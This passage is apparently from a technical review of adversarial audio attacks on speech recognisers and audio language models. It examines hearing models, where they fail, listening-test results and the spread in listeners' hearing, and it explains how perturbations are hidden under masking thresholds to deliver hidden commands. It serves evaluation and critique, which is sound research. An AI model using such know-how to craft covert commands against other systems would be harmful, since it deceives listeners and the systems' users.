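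The models also rely on a fixed link between levels in the file and sound pressure at the ear. Designers of audio encoders do not know how loudly people will play a file. According to Painter and Spanias, designers usually assume that the smallest signal the file can hold plays at near 0 dB SPL, which puts the largest at about 90 dB for 16-bit audio. Painter and Spanias consider this conservative for quiet to moderate listening. But Stuart, an audio engineer with experience of calibrated loudspeakers, estimated that the largest signal would reach about 105 dB one metre from the loudspeaker at a typical home setting for compact discs, and about 112 dB in demonstrations. At that distance, a sound that the encoder's assumption places at the threshold in quiet would be 15 to 22 dB above the threshold.

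Qin and colleagues' rule assigns 96 dB to the loudest component of each recording rather than to the maximum of the file format, so a whisper and a shout receive the same assumed level. On the ITU's laboratory setup, where a signal 18 dB below the digital maximum plays at 78 dBA, only a tone at the maximum would reach 96 dB. The loudest component of a speech recording is usually well below the digital maximum, so the rule assumes fairly loud playback. This makes the rule conservative for faint sounds in silence, but not for every masked sound.

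The model also takes levels directly from the file, which assumes that headphones and loudspeakers reproduce all frequencies equally well. If a pair of headphones boosts 4 kHz by 6 dB, a component at that frequency predicted to be 5 dB below the threshold in quiet is actually 1 dB above it. The model's assumption of a silent room is safer, because background noise adds masking.

The models use greatly simplified rules for maskers. Noise hides a tone much better than a tone hides noise. In experiments that Painter and Spanias describe, a narrow band of noise at 80 dB masked a tone of up to 76 dB, but an 80 dB tone at 1 kHz masked a narrow band of noise only up to 56 dB. The MPEG-1 model therefore sorts maskers into tones and noise. Qin and colleagues treat all maskers as tones, the weaker kind, to make sure that the perturbation is hidden at the threshold they calculate.

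This is the more cautious of the two choices, but it may still allow audible changes. For an 80 dB tone at 1 kHz, the formula gives a limit of 71.6 dB at the tone's frequency, whereas in the experiment, noise was audible above 56 dB. The real gap is wider because the ear responds to the total energy in a critical band, while Qin and colleagues compare each component with the threshold separately. The critical band around 1 kHz contains about 20 of their components. If a perturbation just reaches the limit at every one of them, its total level in the band is about 80 dB, the same as the tone meant to mask it.

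That constructed case uses a single pure tone. Speech contains many maskers, some of them noise-like, so the error will usually be smaller. But Painter and Spanias cite research suggesting that energy-based rules like these may hold only when the masker covers at least as wide a range of frequencies as the sound it masks. The rules could therefore fail for a hiss behind a steady vowel, whose energy is concentrated in narrow peaks.

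Adding the maskers' powers is also a simplification. Whether one sound masks another can depend on their relative phase (how their vibrations line up in time), and the calculation discards phase.

Finally, the models simplify masking over time. A loud sound masks others for 50 to 300 milliseconds after it stops, depending on its strength and duration. It also masks sounds that come just before it, but significant masking of this kind lasts only 1 or 2 milliseconds. Qin and colleagues and *E2E-VGuard* use only masking between frequencies, which is cautious in itself because it ignores the additional masking over time. Schwarzer and colleagues include masking over time, with an effect that fades over 100 milliseconds after a sound and 20 milliseconds before it, and use the highest threshold at each point. On one recording, they found that including it allowed about as strong an effect on the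 machine as raising the thresholds by 3.6 dB.

### What happens when the volume goes up

Suppose a perturbation has a 4 kHz component during a silent pause. The threshold in quiet at that frequency is −3.4 dB, and at the assumed volume the component is 5 dB below it, at −8.4 dB. If the listener turns the volume up by 20 dB, the component rises to 11.6 dB. The threshold stays the same, so the component is now 15 dB above it and should be audible.

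Now suppose that another component, at 1 kHz and 56.6 dB, coincides with a vowel whose strongest part is a 70 dB masker at the same frequency. The component is 5 dB below the limit of 61.6 dB. Turning up the volume by 20 dB raises the masker, the component and the limit by 20 dB each, so the component is still 5 dB below the limit.

When the volume goes up, the masking limit and the added component do not rise by the same amount at every frequency. Two Bark above the masker, raising the volume by 20 dB raises the limit by almost 35 dB, so a component there becomes better hidden. Now suppose researchers calculate the limit with the masker at 90 dB and place a component just under the resulting 64.6 dB. If a listener turns the volume down by 20 dB, the component falls to about 44.6 dB while the limit falls to 29.8 dB, and the same model predicts that the component is audible. In running speech,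 other nearby maskers would often cover it, but a threshold calculated for loud playback is not necessarily safe for quiet playback.

### Why pauses are the weak point

During speech, the prediction depends mainly on the difference in level between the perturbation and the maskers, which the volume control does not change. The prediction is least reliable in silent pauses, where it depends entirely on the threshold in quiet and the assumed volume. A component 5 dB below the threshold becomes audible if the volume is 6 dB higher than assumed or if the listener's threshold is 6 dB lower than average, and both variations are ordinary.

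Pauses in real recordings are seldom completely silent. If a recording contains background noise whose components are 60 dB below the loudest part of the speech, Qin and colleagues' rule puts them at 36 dB, well above the threshold in quiet at most frequencies. The noise then acts as a masker, and it gets louder along with the perturbation. The problem is worst for clean recordings, whose pauses are almost silent.

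For this reason, it matters which component the researchers set to 96 dB. Schönherr and colleagues use the loudest component of the whole utterance. Qin and colleagues write their formula for a single window. If someone applied it to each window separately, the faint noise in a pause would count as a 96 dB sound, and the calculated threshold would be far too high. The formula works in pauses only if the reference comes from the whole recording.

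The length of the window causes a further problem. Qin and colleagues' windows last 128 milliseconds, so every threshold calculated for a shorter pause also reflects the speech on one or both sides. The calculation treats everything in a window as simultaneous, so it may allow a perturbation in the pause that only the neighbouring speech could have masked. Masking that continues after a sound will hide some of this perturbation, but masking before a sound is so brief that there may be little to hide it just before the next word begins.

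Longer pauses have the same weakness near their end. Windows start every 32 milliseconds, so the last window that contains only silence can end as much as 32 milliseconds before the next word. Every later window includes some of that word. The MPEG-1 model uses much shorter windows, of about 12 milliseconds for CD-quality audio, which reduces the problem but gives less detail in frequency.

### What a prediction can establish

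If a perturbation stays below Qin and colleagues' threshold throughout, the model predicts that a listener with the assumed hearing will not notice it when the loudest component plays at 96 dB SPL, over equipment with a flat frequency response, in a silent room. The model cannot show that any real person failed to hear the perturbation, and a different listener or volume requires a new calculation.

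Even under the specified conditions, the prediction extrapolates from experiments with simple tones and bands of noise to speech with an unusual signal added. Audio engineers do not rely on such predictions alone. They also evaluate encoders with formal listening tests, as Painter and Spanias describe. Adversarial audio gives more reason for caution. An encoder's noise comes from rounding and does not tend to fall where the hearing model is wrong, but researchers who adjust a perturbation to have the greatest effect within the model's limit will tend to use all the distortion it allows, including where it allows too much.

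A model's prediction that a change is audible can still be valuable as evidence. If a component in a pause is 15 dB above the average threshold at an ordinary volume, many people can probably hear it, which is good reason to doubt a claim of imperceptibility before anyone has run a test. Researchers can also use a model to find the most revealing condition, by recalculating the thresholds at a range of volumes and locating the moments when the perturbation rises furthest above them. They can then play those moments to listeners first.

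For the same reason, it would help if papers reported the margin by which a perturbation is below the threshold. If the smallest margin in any silent pause is 3 dB, a listener with exactly average hearing could hear the perturbation after turning the volume up by a little more than 3 dB.

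## What listening tests of adversarial audio have found

Only listeners can confirm a hearing model's prediction that a perturbation is inaudible. Since 2018, researchers have played altered recordings to people in laboratories, in browser surveys and on crowdsourcing sites. Some studies report that people notice almost nothing, and others that nearly everyone hears noise. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions.

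The attacks in the 2018 and 2019 studies are now dated. They targeted the speech recognisers of the time, such as Kaldi and DeepSpeech, while some of the newest studies concern language models that accept sound. The lessons about listening tests still apply, because human hearing has not changed and researchers still ask listeners the same few questions.

### One set of recordings, three questions

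In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin and colleagues tested three versions of 100 audiobook sentences: the original, one altered by an older attack that ignored masking, and one altered by a newer attack designed to keep its changes below the masking threshold. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned each person to one of three experiments, which asked different questions about these kinds of recordings. Each person was given 20 tasks, asked to wear headphones and allowed to replay the files. The researchers also included a few questions with obvious answers and removed three people who got them wrong.

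In the first experiment, listeners heard one file and said whether it contained any background noise, such as static, echoes or other voices. They reported noise in 19% of the originals, 23% of the files altered by the newer attack and 66% of those altered by the older attack. In the second, they heard two files, knew that one was a modified version of the other, and chose the more natural one. They preferred the original to the newer attack's version 66% of the time. In the third, they said whether two files were identical. They answered "identical" for 85% of the pairs that repeated one file, 76% of the pairs that matched an original with the newer attack's version, and 24% of the pairs with the older attack.

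Averaging the shares of correct answers on altered and unaltered material in the first and third experiments puts all three results on one scale, where guessing gives 50%. The average is the score listeners would get if half the trials contained a change. For the newer files, the score is 52% in the first experiment, where listeners heard one file alone; 66% in the second, where they chose the more natural of two; and 54.5% in the third, where they were asked whether the files were identical. The first experiment alone would have given no evidence that people hear the change, but the second gives good evidence that they do.

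Two files give a listener more information than one, but that explains only part of the gap. In the standard model of signal detection, people who pick the right file in 66% of pairs and hear noise in 19% of clean files should hear noise in about 38% of altered files. These listeners heard it in 23%. One likely reason is that without the original, a listener cannot know whether a slight roughness belongs to the speaker's voice. Listeners were also asked about background noise, and they may not have counted a distorted voice as that.

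Qin and colleagues report that listeners heard noise in 23% of altered files and 19% of clean files, which is not a significant difference. This offers only limited reassurance, because the test may have been too small to detect a sizeable difference. If the 77 remaining listeners were spread evenly over the experiments and kinds of file, each percentage comes from about 170 answers, and the data are compatible with people hearing noise up to 13 percentage points more often in the altered files than in the originals.

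The word "imperceptible" in the title therefore fits the first experiment better than the other two. The paper defines an altered recording as imperceptible if "humans cannot differentiate" it from the original, so a preference of 66% for the original counts against the claim. The paper also uses "effectively imperceptible" in the abstract and "nearly imperceptible", which is the most accurate of the three terms, in the discussion of earlier work.

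### Recordings designed to survive playback

A loudspeaker and a room change any recording they reproduce, and none of the files designed only to be inaudible still worked after simulated playback in a room. Qin and colleagues therefore made further files, some with a masking limit and some without, that could survive simulated playback. These are the "robust" files in the paper's title. They repeated all three experiments with them.

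Listeners heard noise in 83% of the files that combined robustness with the masking limit, compared with 6% of the clean files. They identified the original in 89% of pairs and judged the two versions different 71% of the time. Without the masking limit, they heard noise in 100% of the robust files, identified the original in 97% of pairs, and judged the versions different 95% of the time. Listeners who compared the two robust versions directly found the one with the limit less distorted 91% of the time. The limit clearly helped, but most people could still hear the change, and no single set of files in the paper was both robust and hard to hear.

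Listeners had heard noise in 19% of the clean files in the first round, about three times the later 6%. Qin and colleagues suggest that people recognise clean files more easily when they have just heard obviously noisy ones. If so, the share of files that people call noisy depends on the other files in the test, and a figure from one study cannot be used as the baseline for another.

### Hearing a difference without knowing which version is the original

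In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023), listeners judged 82% of the original files clean but only 36% of the best-hidden altered files. The 25 listeners, colleagues and friends of the researchers, filled in a browser survey on their own phones or computers. About two-thirds used headphones, and 72% were between 21 and 30 years old.

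Listeners in the survey who heard an original and its best-hidden altered version called the pair identical 44% of the time, compared with 90% when both files were the original. They never called the pair identical when the altered version came from an older kind of attack that ignored masking. But when asked which of two files was the original, they were right 80% of the time for both kinds of attack.

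The figure for the best-hidden files makes sense, because listeners who heard no difference in 44% of pairs, guessed on those, and answered the rest correctly would be right 78% of the time. The figure for the older attack is more surprising. Listeners had heard a difference in every pair from that attack, yet in a fifth of cases they evidently took the altered file for the original. A test in which people pick the original, or the more natural version, can therefore understate how often they hear a change. Each percentage comes from only about 50 answers, so the exact values are uncertain.

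The table puts both studies on the common scale, rounded to whole percentages.

| Altered files | One file alone | Choosing the original | Identical or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, older attack | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Qin and colleagues, hidden by masking | 52% | 66% | 55% |
| Qin and colleagues, hidden and robust | 89% | 89% | about 78% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, older attack | 84% | 80% | 95% |
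| Ettenhofer and colleagues, hidden by masking | 73% | 80% | 73% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, hidden and robust | 88% | 86% | 95% |

The "about 78%" assumes that listeners in the second round called repeated files identical as often as in the first.

The two studies' results differ most for files hidden by masking and heard alone, where the scores are 52% and 73%. The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap. Qin and colleagues asked about background noise, while Ettenhofer and colleagues asked about "unusual noise, artifacts, manipulations", which is broader and suggests that the file may have been tampered with. The hearing models also differed. Qin and colleagues cautiously treated every masker as a tone, whereas Ettenhofer and colleagues distinguished tones from noise, which allows louder perturbations near noise-like sounds. The audio player in the Ettenhofer survey also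 displayed a small picture of each waveform, which could have raised the scores by letting listeners see differences they did not hear.

One result from the 2023 study supports the idea behind the hearing models, that where the added energy lies matters more to listeners than how much of it there is. When listeners ranked four altered versions of a recording from best (1) to worst (4), the best-hidden version had an average rank of 1.18, while the older kind of attack had 2.58. Yet the best-hidden perturbations were stronger, with an average SNR of about 7 dB instead of 23 dB, which means they had about 37 times as much power relative to the recording.

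### When listeners answer "identical" by default

Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022), in *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples*, ran a same-or-different test and found no sign that people heard their adversarial perturbations. The perturbations were meant to mislead a neural network that predicts how people would rate speech quality, and each peaked at least 30 dB below the speech's peak. Thirty-five people each judged 30 pairs of files, with no time limit and unlimited replays. One file was altered in 21 of the pairs, and the files were identical in the other nine.

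Each listener gave between 8 and 17 correct answers, while random guessing would average 15. Since nobody scored significantly above 15, Lin and colleagues conclude that the perturbations are likely imperceptible.

Fifteen correct answers is the wrong comparison, because it assumes that a guesser uses both answers equally often. These listeners mostly answered "identical", and at most 10 of the 35 answered "different" for any pair. Someone who always answers "identical" gets 9 right. Someone who hears nothing but answers "different" for a random quarter of the pairs gets 12 on average. A listener who hears a third of the changes and answers "identical" to everything else gets 16, which the paper's test would treat as guessing.

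The corrected comparison does not show that anyone heard the changes, either. The best score, 17, could come from a person who answered "different" eight times and was right each time. Eight pairs chosen at random would all be altered ones about 3.5% of the time, so one such result among 35 people is not surprising. The two pairs most often called different, with ten such answers each, also suggest that listeners had little basis for their answers, since one of those pairs consisted of identical files. The study is therefore some of the better evidence for a change that people seldom hear, but the total scores leave out the most important measure, how much more often listeners answered "different" when the files did differ.

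### What people make of a file heard alone

In several studies, listeners judged only whether a file sounded wrong, without the original for comparison. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma altered four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. Between 32% and 56% of the 25 listeners for each clip said they had heard something abnormal, but none reported hearing a message. One compared the sound to a bad Skype connection, another heard what seemed to be birds in the background, and some thought the pop song was highly compressed.

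These figures fit the paper's verdict of "almost unnoticeable" only if that verdict refers to the hidden message. Yakura and Sakuma's survey also included no unaltered clips, so we don't know how many people would have called the original music abnormal. If the figure were 19%, as in Qin and colleagues' first experiment, the clip that the fewest people called abnormal (8 of 25) might be no worse than clean music, while the clip that the most people called abnormal (14 of 25) would stand out.

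Asking listeners whether they hear anything abnormal can fail to reveal large changes. In one clip, the perturbation was almost as powerful as the music, with an SNR of 0.2 dB, but only 48% of listeners found anything abnormal. A change of that size would be very hard to miss if the clip were played beside the original. People who don't know how a recording should sound may accept a lot of distortion as part of it.

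Listeners may also notice a noise but blame something other than the recording. In *SirenAttack*, 49% of the 200 online participants found the altered clips at least a little noisy. When asked about the source, only 7% of all participants thought the noise came from the recording, and the others who heard it blamed their device or something else. *SirenAttack* counts this as evidence of stealth. It is some evidence that people would not become suspicious, since someone who blames a cheap loudspeaker has no reason to investigate. The paper gives no matching figures for the ordinary clips, which some listeners may also have found noisy.

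These surveys all asked people directly about noise or abnormal sounds, which makes them listen for such sounds. *GhostPrefix* (2026) avoided this by telling 20 online listeners that they would hear normal recordings of everyday sounds, such as traffic, alarms and door knocks, without mentioning that some clips were adversarial. The listeners then rated how natural and how unusual each clip was. This is closer to how a bystander would hear the clips, although people in a listening study still pay more attention than a bystander would.

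### Whether the words come through

Listeners have given much more consistent answers about which words they heard. Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people at their university to transcribe 21 recordings through headphones in a soundproofed chamber. Nine were original sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, nine were altered, and three contained only the perturbation. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked.

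The listeners' transcripts had a word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct text) of 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered recordings. Both rates are high partly because none of the listeners were native speakers of English. Nobody recognised any speech in the recordings that contained only the perturbation, which is a demanding check because those listeners had no other sound to distract them from a hidden message. The only words that the transcripts of altered recordings shared with the hidden text were short, frequent ones, such as "is" and "the", that also occurred in the original sentences.

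These results agree with the near-equal recognition of words in *SirenAttack* and with the 2023 study, whose listeners transcribed every version correctly. Only one listener in that study heard any part of a hidden sentence, the word "please", and only in the older kind of attack. Yakura and Sakuma cite a still wider gap from *CommanderSong*, a 2018 study of altered songs in which about 65% of participants noticed abnormal noises but only 2.2% realised that the lyrics had changed.

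The pattern has exceptions. In the zero-query study described in the first section, a fair share of listeners using headphones could understand the hidden commands. Intelligibility depends on the attack, so researchers have to test each one.

Equal error rates say little about whether the change is audible, because people also understand speech through static and over bad telephone lines.

### Ratings of quality

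Schönherr and colleagues followed the transcription test with a MUSHRA test, in which listeners rate several versions of a sound against the original. Thirty people took part, again with headphones in the soundproofed chamber, and the researchers excluded three who failed to meet the criteria for reliable ratings. The test used nine recordings, three each of speech, music and birdsong. Each came in four altered versions, and a hearing model limited the changes in three of them.

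The hidden copy of the original got 100 points in almost all cases, and listeners normally rated it higher than the altered versions, so most of them could tell which file was the original. The versions limited by the hearing model scored significantly higher than the one without a limit, so the model made the change less objectionable. Listeners often rated the limited versions close to the original, with more than 80 points, for only one recording, which was of birdsong.

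These scores can't be compared directly with those from other studies, because Schönherr and colleagues replaced the standard anchors with their own altered version made without a limit. If that version was very noisy, the others may have seemed better by contrast.

Schönherr and colleagues object that a direct comparison is a harsher test than a real attack, in which the listener does not know the original. This is a fair defence of the attack, but it does not support their statement that the altered files are "barely or even impossible to distinguish" from the originals, because the listeners who gave the ratings did distinguish them.

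*Dompteur* used the same kind of test to check whether a defence made adversarial changes audible. The defence trains a speech recogniser to ignore sounds that people cannot hear, which should force an attacker to make audible changes. The 355 listeners, recruited on Mechanical Turk and aged about 42 on average, each rated two recordings each of speech, music and birdsong. Each recording came in six versions: the original, an anchor, an altered version aimed at an ordinary recogniser, and one aimed at each of three settings of the defence.

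*Dompteur* reports that the version of the audio people heard explained 76.5% of the variation in their ratings, and takes this as strong support for the claim that the defence makes attacks noticeable. The support is weaker than it seems, because the six versions include an untouched original and a deliberately bad anchor, which alone would produce large differences in the ratings whatever the defence did. The physical measurements are stronger evidence. In the paper's speech experiments with the second-strongest setting that still let any attack through, the perturbation had more energy than the speech, so hardly anyone could miss it.

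*Dompteur* also had the easier claim to support, that the changes were audible. An online test with uncontrolled equipment can show this, but it cannot show that a change is inaudible.

Some recent work no longer claims inaudibility. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) reports an average listener rating of 3.01 on a quality scale and compares the noise to that of a café or a street. Its stated aim is to keep the recording usable "rather than to achieve true imperceptibility". The ratings can support a claim of usability, since a recording can be obviously noisy and still usable.

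### Detection rises gradually with level

Most studies test each altered recording at a single strength and report whether people noticed the change. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) instead mixed synthetic speech into the soundtracks of 30 videos at seven volumes. Sixteen people gave 180 ratings, reporting for each video whether they thought someone had added a voice and how much of it they could understand. Detection grew with volume, though the added sound was ordinary speech that named a wrong answer, unlike the faint signals in most of the other studies.

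The table gives the results for five of the volumes, with levels relative to the loudest.

| Level of the added speech | Noticed an added voice | Understood at least some words |
|---|---|---|
| −32 dB | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| −26 dB | 34.8% | 8.7% |
| −18 dB | 69.6% | 34.8% |
| −12 dB | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| 0 dB | 100% | 100% |

The share of ratings in which listeners reported a voice rises from under a quarter to nearly all over a range of 20 dB, so no level in the table separates an inaudible voice from an audible one. A study could have reported that most people noticed nothing if it had tested only the quietest of these levels, or that nearly everyone noticed a voice if it had tested only −12 dB.

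Interpolation between the points in the table gives roughly −22 dB as the level at which people reported a voice in half of the ratings, and roughly −16 dB as the level at which they reported some intelligible words in half. Between those levels, many people can tell that somebody is talking but cannot make out the words. Even at the loudest level, people understood every word in only 82.6% of ratings.

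Chen and Ghadiyaram describe some of the added speech as imperceptible to most people, apparently referring to the speech added at −26 dB. Listeners reported no added voice in 65% of ratings at that level, so "most" is accurate, but a sound that a third of listeners notice is not imperceptible in the ordinary sense. The percentages are also rough, because each comes from only 22 or 23 ratings. At the quietest level in the table, listeners reported a voice in five of 22 ratings, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 45%. Some of those five reports may have been false alarms, which is why the study also included unchanged videos.

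The same reasoning applies to the other tests. Qin and colleagues' 66% is one point on a curve for their files, and a slightly stronger or weaker perturbation would have given a different figure. Researchers can compare two attacks fairly only if they know where each lies on its curve.

### What the tests agree on, and what they leave out

In almost every study that tested this, listeners still understood the original words and very few heard the hidden ones. Limiting the changes with a hearing model also helped in every study that compared altered files with and without those limits. But in all three of those studies that also played the altered files beside the originals, listeners told the two apart more often than chance would predict. In the studies by Qin, Ettenhofer and their colleagues, most listeners noticed something wrong with files designed to survive playback through a loudspeaker,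 whether or not a hearing model had been used to shape them. Only about a third to just over half of listeners found Yakura and Sakuma's clips abnormal, which were also designed to survive playback.

Tests in which listeners failed to detect the changes are rarer. Besides the study by Lin and colleagues, *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) reports an ABX test of sounds near the upper limit of human hearing. Participants sat about a metre from a loudspeaker, where the sound level was about 70 dB. They could not reliably tell the altered sound from background noise alone in any of the environments, and they rated the difference at 4.92 or higher on a scale where 5 means indistinguishable. This null result does not establish what other people would hear at other levels.

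Reporting a playback level, such as the 70 dB, is unusual. *SirenAttack*, *Dompteur*, and Qin, Schönherr, Yakura, Ettenhofer, Lin and their colleagues all describe their listening tests without giving the sound level at the listener's ear. Without it, nobody can tell whether the 66% in Qin and colleagues' study comes from quiet or loud playback, or repeat the test at the same level. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026), in which 112 students rated how audible a noise was, kept the volume fixed throughout each session. This makes one person's ratings comparable with each other, but comparing them with another person's requires a measured level.

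None of those seven studies describes a hearing test either, and the control questions in several of them involved only obvious differences. Ettenhofer and colleagues argue that their mostly young participants should better show the most that people can hear. That is sensible, but they asked participants' ages and did not measure their hearing. Qin and colleagues recorded no personal details, so they could not report ages, which they regret.

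Results for individual listeners are almost as scarce. Lin and colleagues show how many people got each score, but other papers usually give only an average. Readers then can't tell whether a figure like 66% means that every listener heard the change occasionally or that about a third of them heard it every time. In the second case, an attacker who plays the recording in a crowded room should expect someone to notice. The researchers must have had each listener's answers, and a chart of scores per listener would take only a few lines.

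## How listeners differ in what they can hear

A recording with 16,000 samples per second can hold frequencies up to 8 kHz. To hear a tone at that frequency, a typical American man in his sixties needs it to be 47.5 dB stronger than one in his twenties does, which is more than 50,000 times the power. People also differ in how well they pick out a faint sound from a louder one, what they have learned to listen for, and whether they are listening.

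### Age

Audiologists test hearing by finding the faintest pure tone a person can detect at each of several frequencies. They state each threshold in dB HL (hearing level), which is relative to a reference for young adults with normal hearing. Someone with a threshold of 30 dB HL at 4 kHz needs a 4 kHz tone to be 30 dB stronger than the reference to detect it.

The international standard ISO 7029 gives the median threshold at age Y as α(Y − 18)^β, where α and β depend on sex and frequency. *Audiometric Findings in Senior Adults of 80 Years and Older* (De Raedemaeker, Foulon and colleagues, 2022) lists the values from the 2017 edition. For men at 8 kHz, α is 0.00506 and β is 2.328, so the median is 0.5 dB at age 25, 11 dB at 45 and about 40 dB at 65.

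Measured thresholds are often higher than the ISO formula predicts. *Trends in prevalence of hearing loss in adults in the USA 1999–2018* (Mo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hearing tests from a national health survey. The table shows median thresholds in dB HL for people without ear infections, tinnitus or noise exposure, next to the ISO medians for age 65.

| Frequency | Men 20–29 | Men 60–69 | ISO, men at 65 | Women 20–29 | Women 60–69 | ISO, women at 65 |
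|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 5 | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 11 |
| 4 kHz | 5 | 35 | 26 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| 8 kHz | 10 | 57.5 | 40 | 10 | 37.5 | 30 |

Mo and colleagues compare the 57.5 dB with an ISO value of 30 dB, but the formula gives 30 dB for age 60, so the comparison overstates the gap. Even compared with the standard's value for age 65, the survey median for men at 8 kHz is about 18 dB higher.

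These differences can reverse the result of a listening test. In the earlier example of a silent pause, turning up the volume raised a 4 kHz component to 15 dB above the average young listener's threshold. About 90% of the men in their twenties in the survey had thresholds low enough to hear it, compared with between 10% and 25% of the men in their sixties. Most students in a listening test would therefore hear the component, while most retired men would miss it.

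Hearing also differs among people of the same age. At 8 kHz, the most sensitive tenth of men in their twenties had thresholds of 2.5 dB or lower, and the least sensitive tenth had thresholds of 22.5 dB or higher.

Hearing above 8 kHz declines much earlier in life. In *Extended high-frequency audiometry*, Škerková, Kovalová and colleagues (2022) tested 316 Czech adults who considered their hearing normal and had thresholds below 25 dB at the main speech frequencies. For men at 14 kHz, the median threshold was 7.5 dB at ages 18 to 24, 40 dB at 35 to 44, and 75 dB at 55 to 64. At 16 kHz, 52% of the oldest men's ears gave no response. The groups were small, with only 32 ears from the youngest men, but the decline with age is very large. It doesn't matter for speech files that stop at 8 kHz, but it matters a great deal for music files and for tests of sounds near the upper limit of hearing, such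 as the one in *Sirens' Whisper*. In such a test, a panel of 50-year-olds might not hear sounds that are obvious to a teenager.

For faint sounds in silence, the threshold data support Ettenhofer and colleagues' view that young participants show the most that people can hear. But a panel of people in their twenties gives a poor estimate of how often the public would notice a change, because older listeners miss many faint high-frequency sounds that the panel hears. Such a panel also leaves out nearly everyone with hearing loss. In the US survey, about 2% of people in their twenties had hearing loss (an average threshold of 20 dB or more in the better ear), compared with 44% of people in their sixties and 90% of those over 80. A random panel of 25 people in their twenties would more likely than not include nobody with hearing loss.

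### Hearing loss and masking

The most common kind of hearing loss, which comes from damage to the inner ear, raises hearing thresholds and also changes how one sound masks another. People who have it may therefore hear some changes that other listeners cannot, and a test that leaves them out could miss those changes.

Masking depends on the ear's filters. In the usual model, described in *Characterizing Suprathreshold Auditory Function*, a listener detects a tone in noise by using the filter with the best ratio of tone to noise, and only the noise that passes through that filter masks the tone. A filter twice as wide lets in twice as much steady broadband noise, so the tone must be 3 dB stronger to be detected.

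Auditory filters widen with hearing loss on average, but *Acoustic coordinated reset therapy for tinnitus with perceptually relevant frequency spacing* notes that their width differs markedly between people with the same degree of loss. *Treatment Tone Spacing and Acute Effects of Acoustic Coordinated Reset Stimulation* calls the link between hearing threshold and filter width weak and recommends measuring the width directly. An ordinary hearing test therefore does not show how strongly a recording will mask a perturbation for a particular person.

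Even in people with normal hearing, the spread of masking to neighbouring frequencies considerably affects speech recognition. *The Effects of Sensorineural Hearing Impairment on Asynchronous Glimpsing of Speech* (Ozmeral, Buss and Hall, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which listeners identified consonants against fluctuating bands of noise. When neighbouring bands went to different ears, so that they could no longer mask each other's gaps, listeners tolerated noise 5.1 to 8.5 dB stronger relative to the speech. People with inner-ear hearing loss are more susceptible to this spread of masking.

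In *The role of cochlear place coding in the perception of frequency modulation*, 56 participants listened for a brief tone just after a 1 kHz masker, and the researchers measured how steeply the masking fell away on each side of 1 kHz. Below 1 kHz, the slope averaged 49 dB per octave but ranged from −24 to 128 across individuals. Repeated measurements agreed closely, so most of this range reflects real differences between people. The hearing model that Qin and colleagues used applies the same slope to everyone, 27 dB per Bark, or about 115 dB per octave just below 1 kHz. The figures are not directly comparable, because the model describes masking between simultaneous sounds, but no single slope could fit all 56 people.

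Wider filters and greater spread of masking make a perturbation harder to hear, but hearing loss can also make one easier to hear, for example when people who have trouble following speech turn up the volume. Suppose a man with the median thresholds for his sixties plays a recording 20 dB louder than a man in his twenties would. A 1 kHz component in a silent pause is then 20 dB stronger at the older man's ear, while his threshold at that frequency is only 7.5 dB higher. Relative to threshold, the component is therefore 12.5 dB stronger for him than for the younger man.

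Hearing aids could have a similar effect, because they amplify some frequencies more than others. In *Bit-rate reduced audio and hearing loss*, a mailing-list message from the hearing-aid maker Oticon, Bramsløw (2002) speculates that an aid could unmask the coding noise in compressed music. For example, in the model, a 70 dB masker at 1 kHz hides a component at 1,355 Hz up to 29.8 dB. If an aid amplifies a 25 dB component by 15 dB but does not amplify the masker, the component reaches 40 dB, about 10 dB over the limit. Whether the wearer hears it depends on their own threshold and the width of their filters, which may cancel out the difference.

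Bramsløw's idea was only a suggestion, and this example is only arithmetic, but it gives reason to doubt that a panel with excellent hearing will notice everything other listeners notice. People with hearing loss need their own tests, at the volume they choose and with their hearing aids in.

### Training and natural ability

In *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners*, the best-known comparison of the two groups, Olive (2003) had 256 untrained people and a panel of 12 trained listeners judge the same four loudspeakers over 18 months. The untrained listeners were audio retailers, marketing and sales staff, professional audio reviewers and students.

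Olive measured performance with an F statistic, which compares how much a person's ratings differ between loudspeakers with how much they vary when the person rates the same loudspeaker again. A high value means that the listener distinguishes between loudspeakers clearly and consistently. The professional reviewers scored about a fifth as high as the trained panel (Olive, 2008). If both groups had rated the loudspeakers equally far apart, the reviewers' repeat ratings would have been a little over twice as scattered as the panel's.

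The groups did agree on which loudspeakers they preferred. Olive concludes that a company can safely use a trained panel to predict what consumers will like, although trained listeners tend to give lower ratings. A trained panel can't safely predict whether consumers will hear an adversarial perturbation, because trained listeners may hear one that untrained listeners miss. For the same reason, a test with untrained listeners doesn't show that trained listeners can't hear the perturbation.

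The loudspeaker study is also limited as evidence about faint sounds, because it measured how consistently people rated products that presumably sounded quite different. A person could rate inconsistently and still have sharp hearing. The trained listeners may have been better even before training, since Olive recommends careful selection as well as training. Trained listeners' advantage in the high-resolution audio experiments is more relevant, because those tests measured detection.

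Training teaches people, among other things, where to listen. Olive (2010) notes that trained listeners can describe precisely what they perceive, and that training sessions unexpectedly showed which pieces of music best reveal common distortions. A comparable programme for adversarial audio would start with strong perturbations and gradually weaken them, telling listeners after each trial whether they were right. Listeners would learn whether to attend to a hiss in the pauses or a roughness in the vowels, and their results would show researchers which clips are hardest to alter without anyone noticing.

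Tests with better listeners also need far fewer trials. Detecting a true success rate of 55% takes about 780 trials, as calculated earlier. If training raised the rate to 70%, about 47 would be enough.

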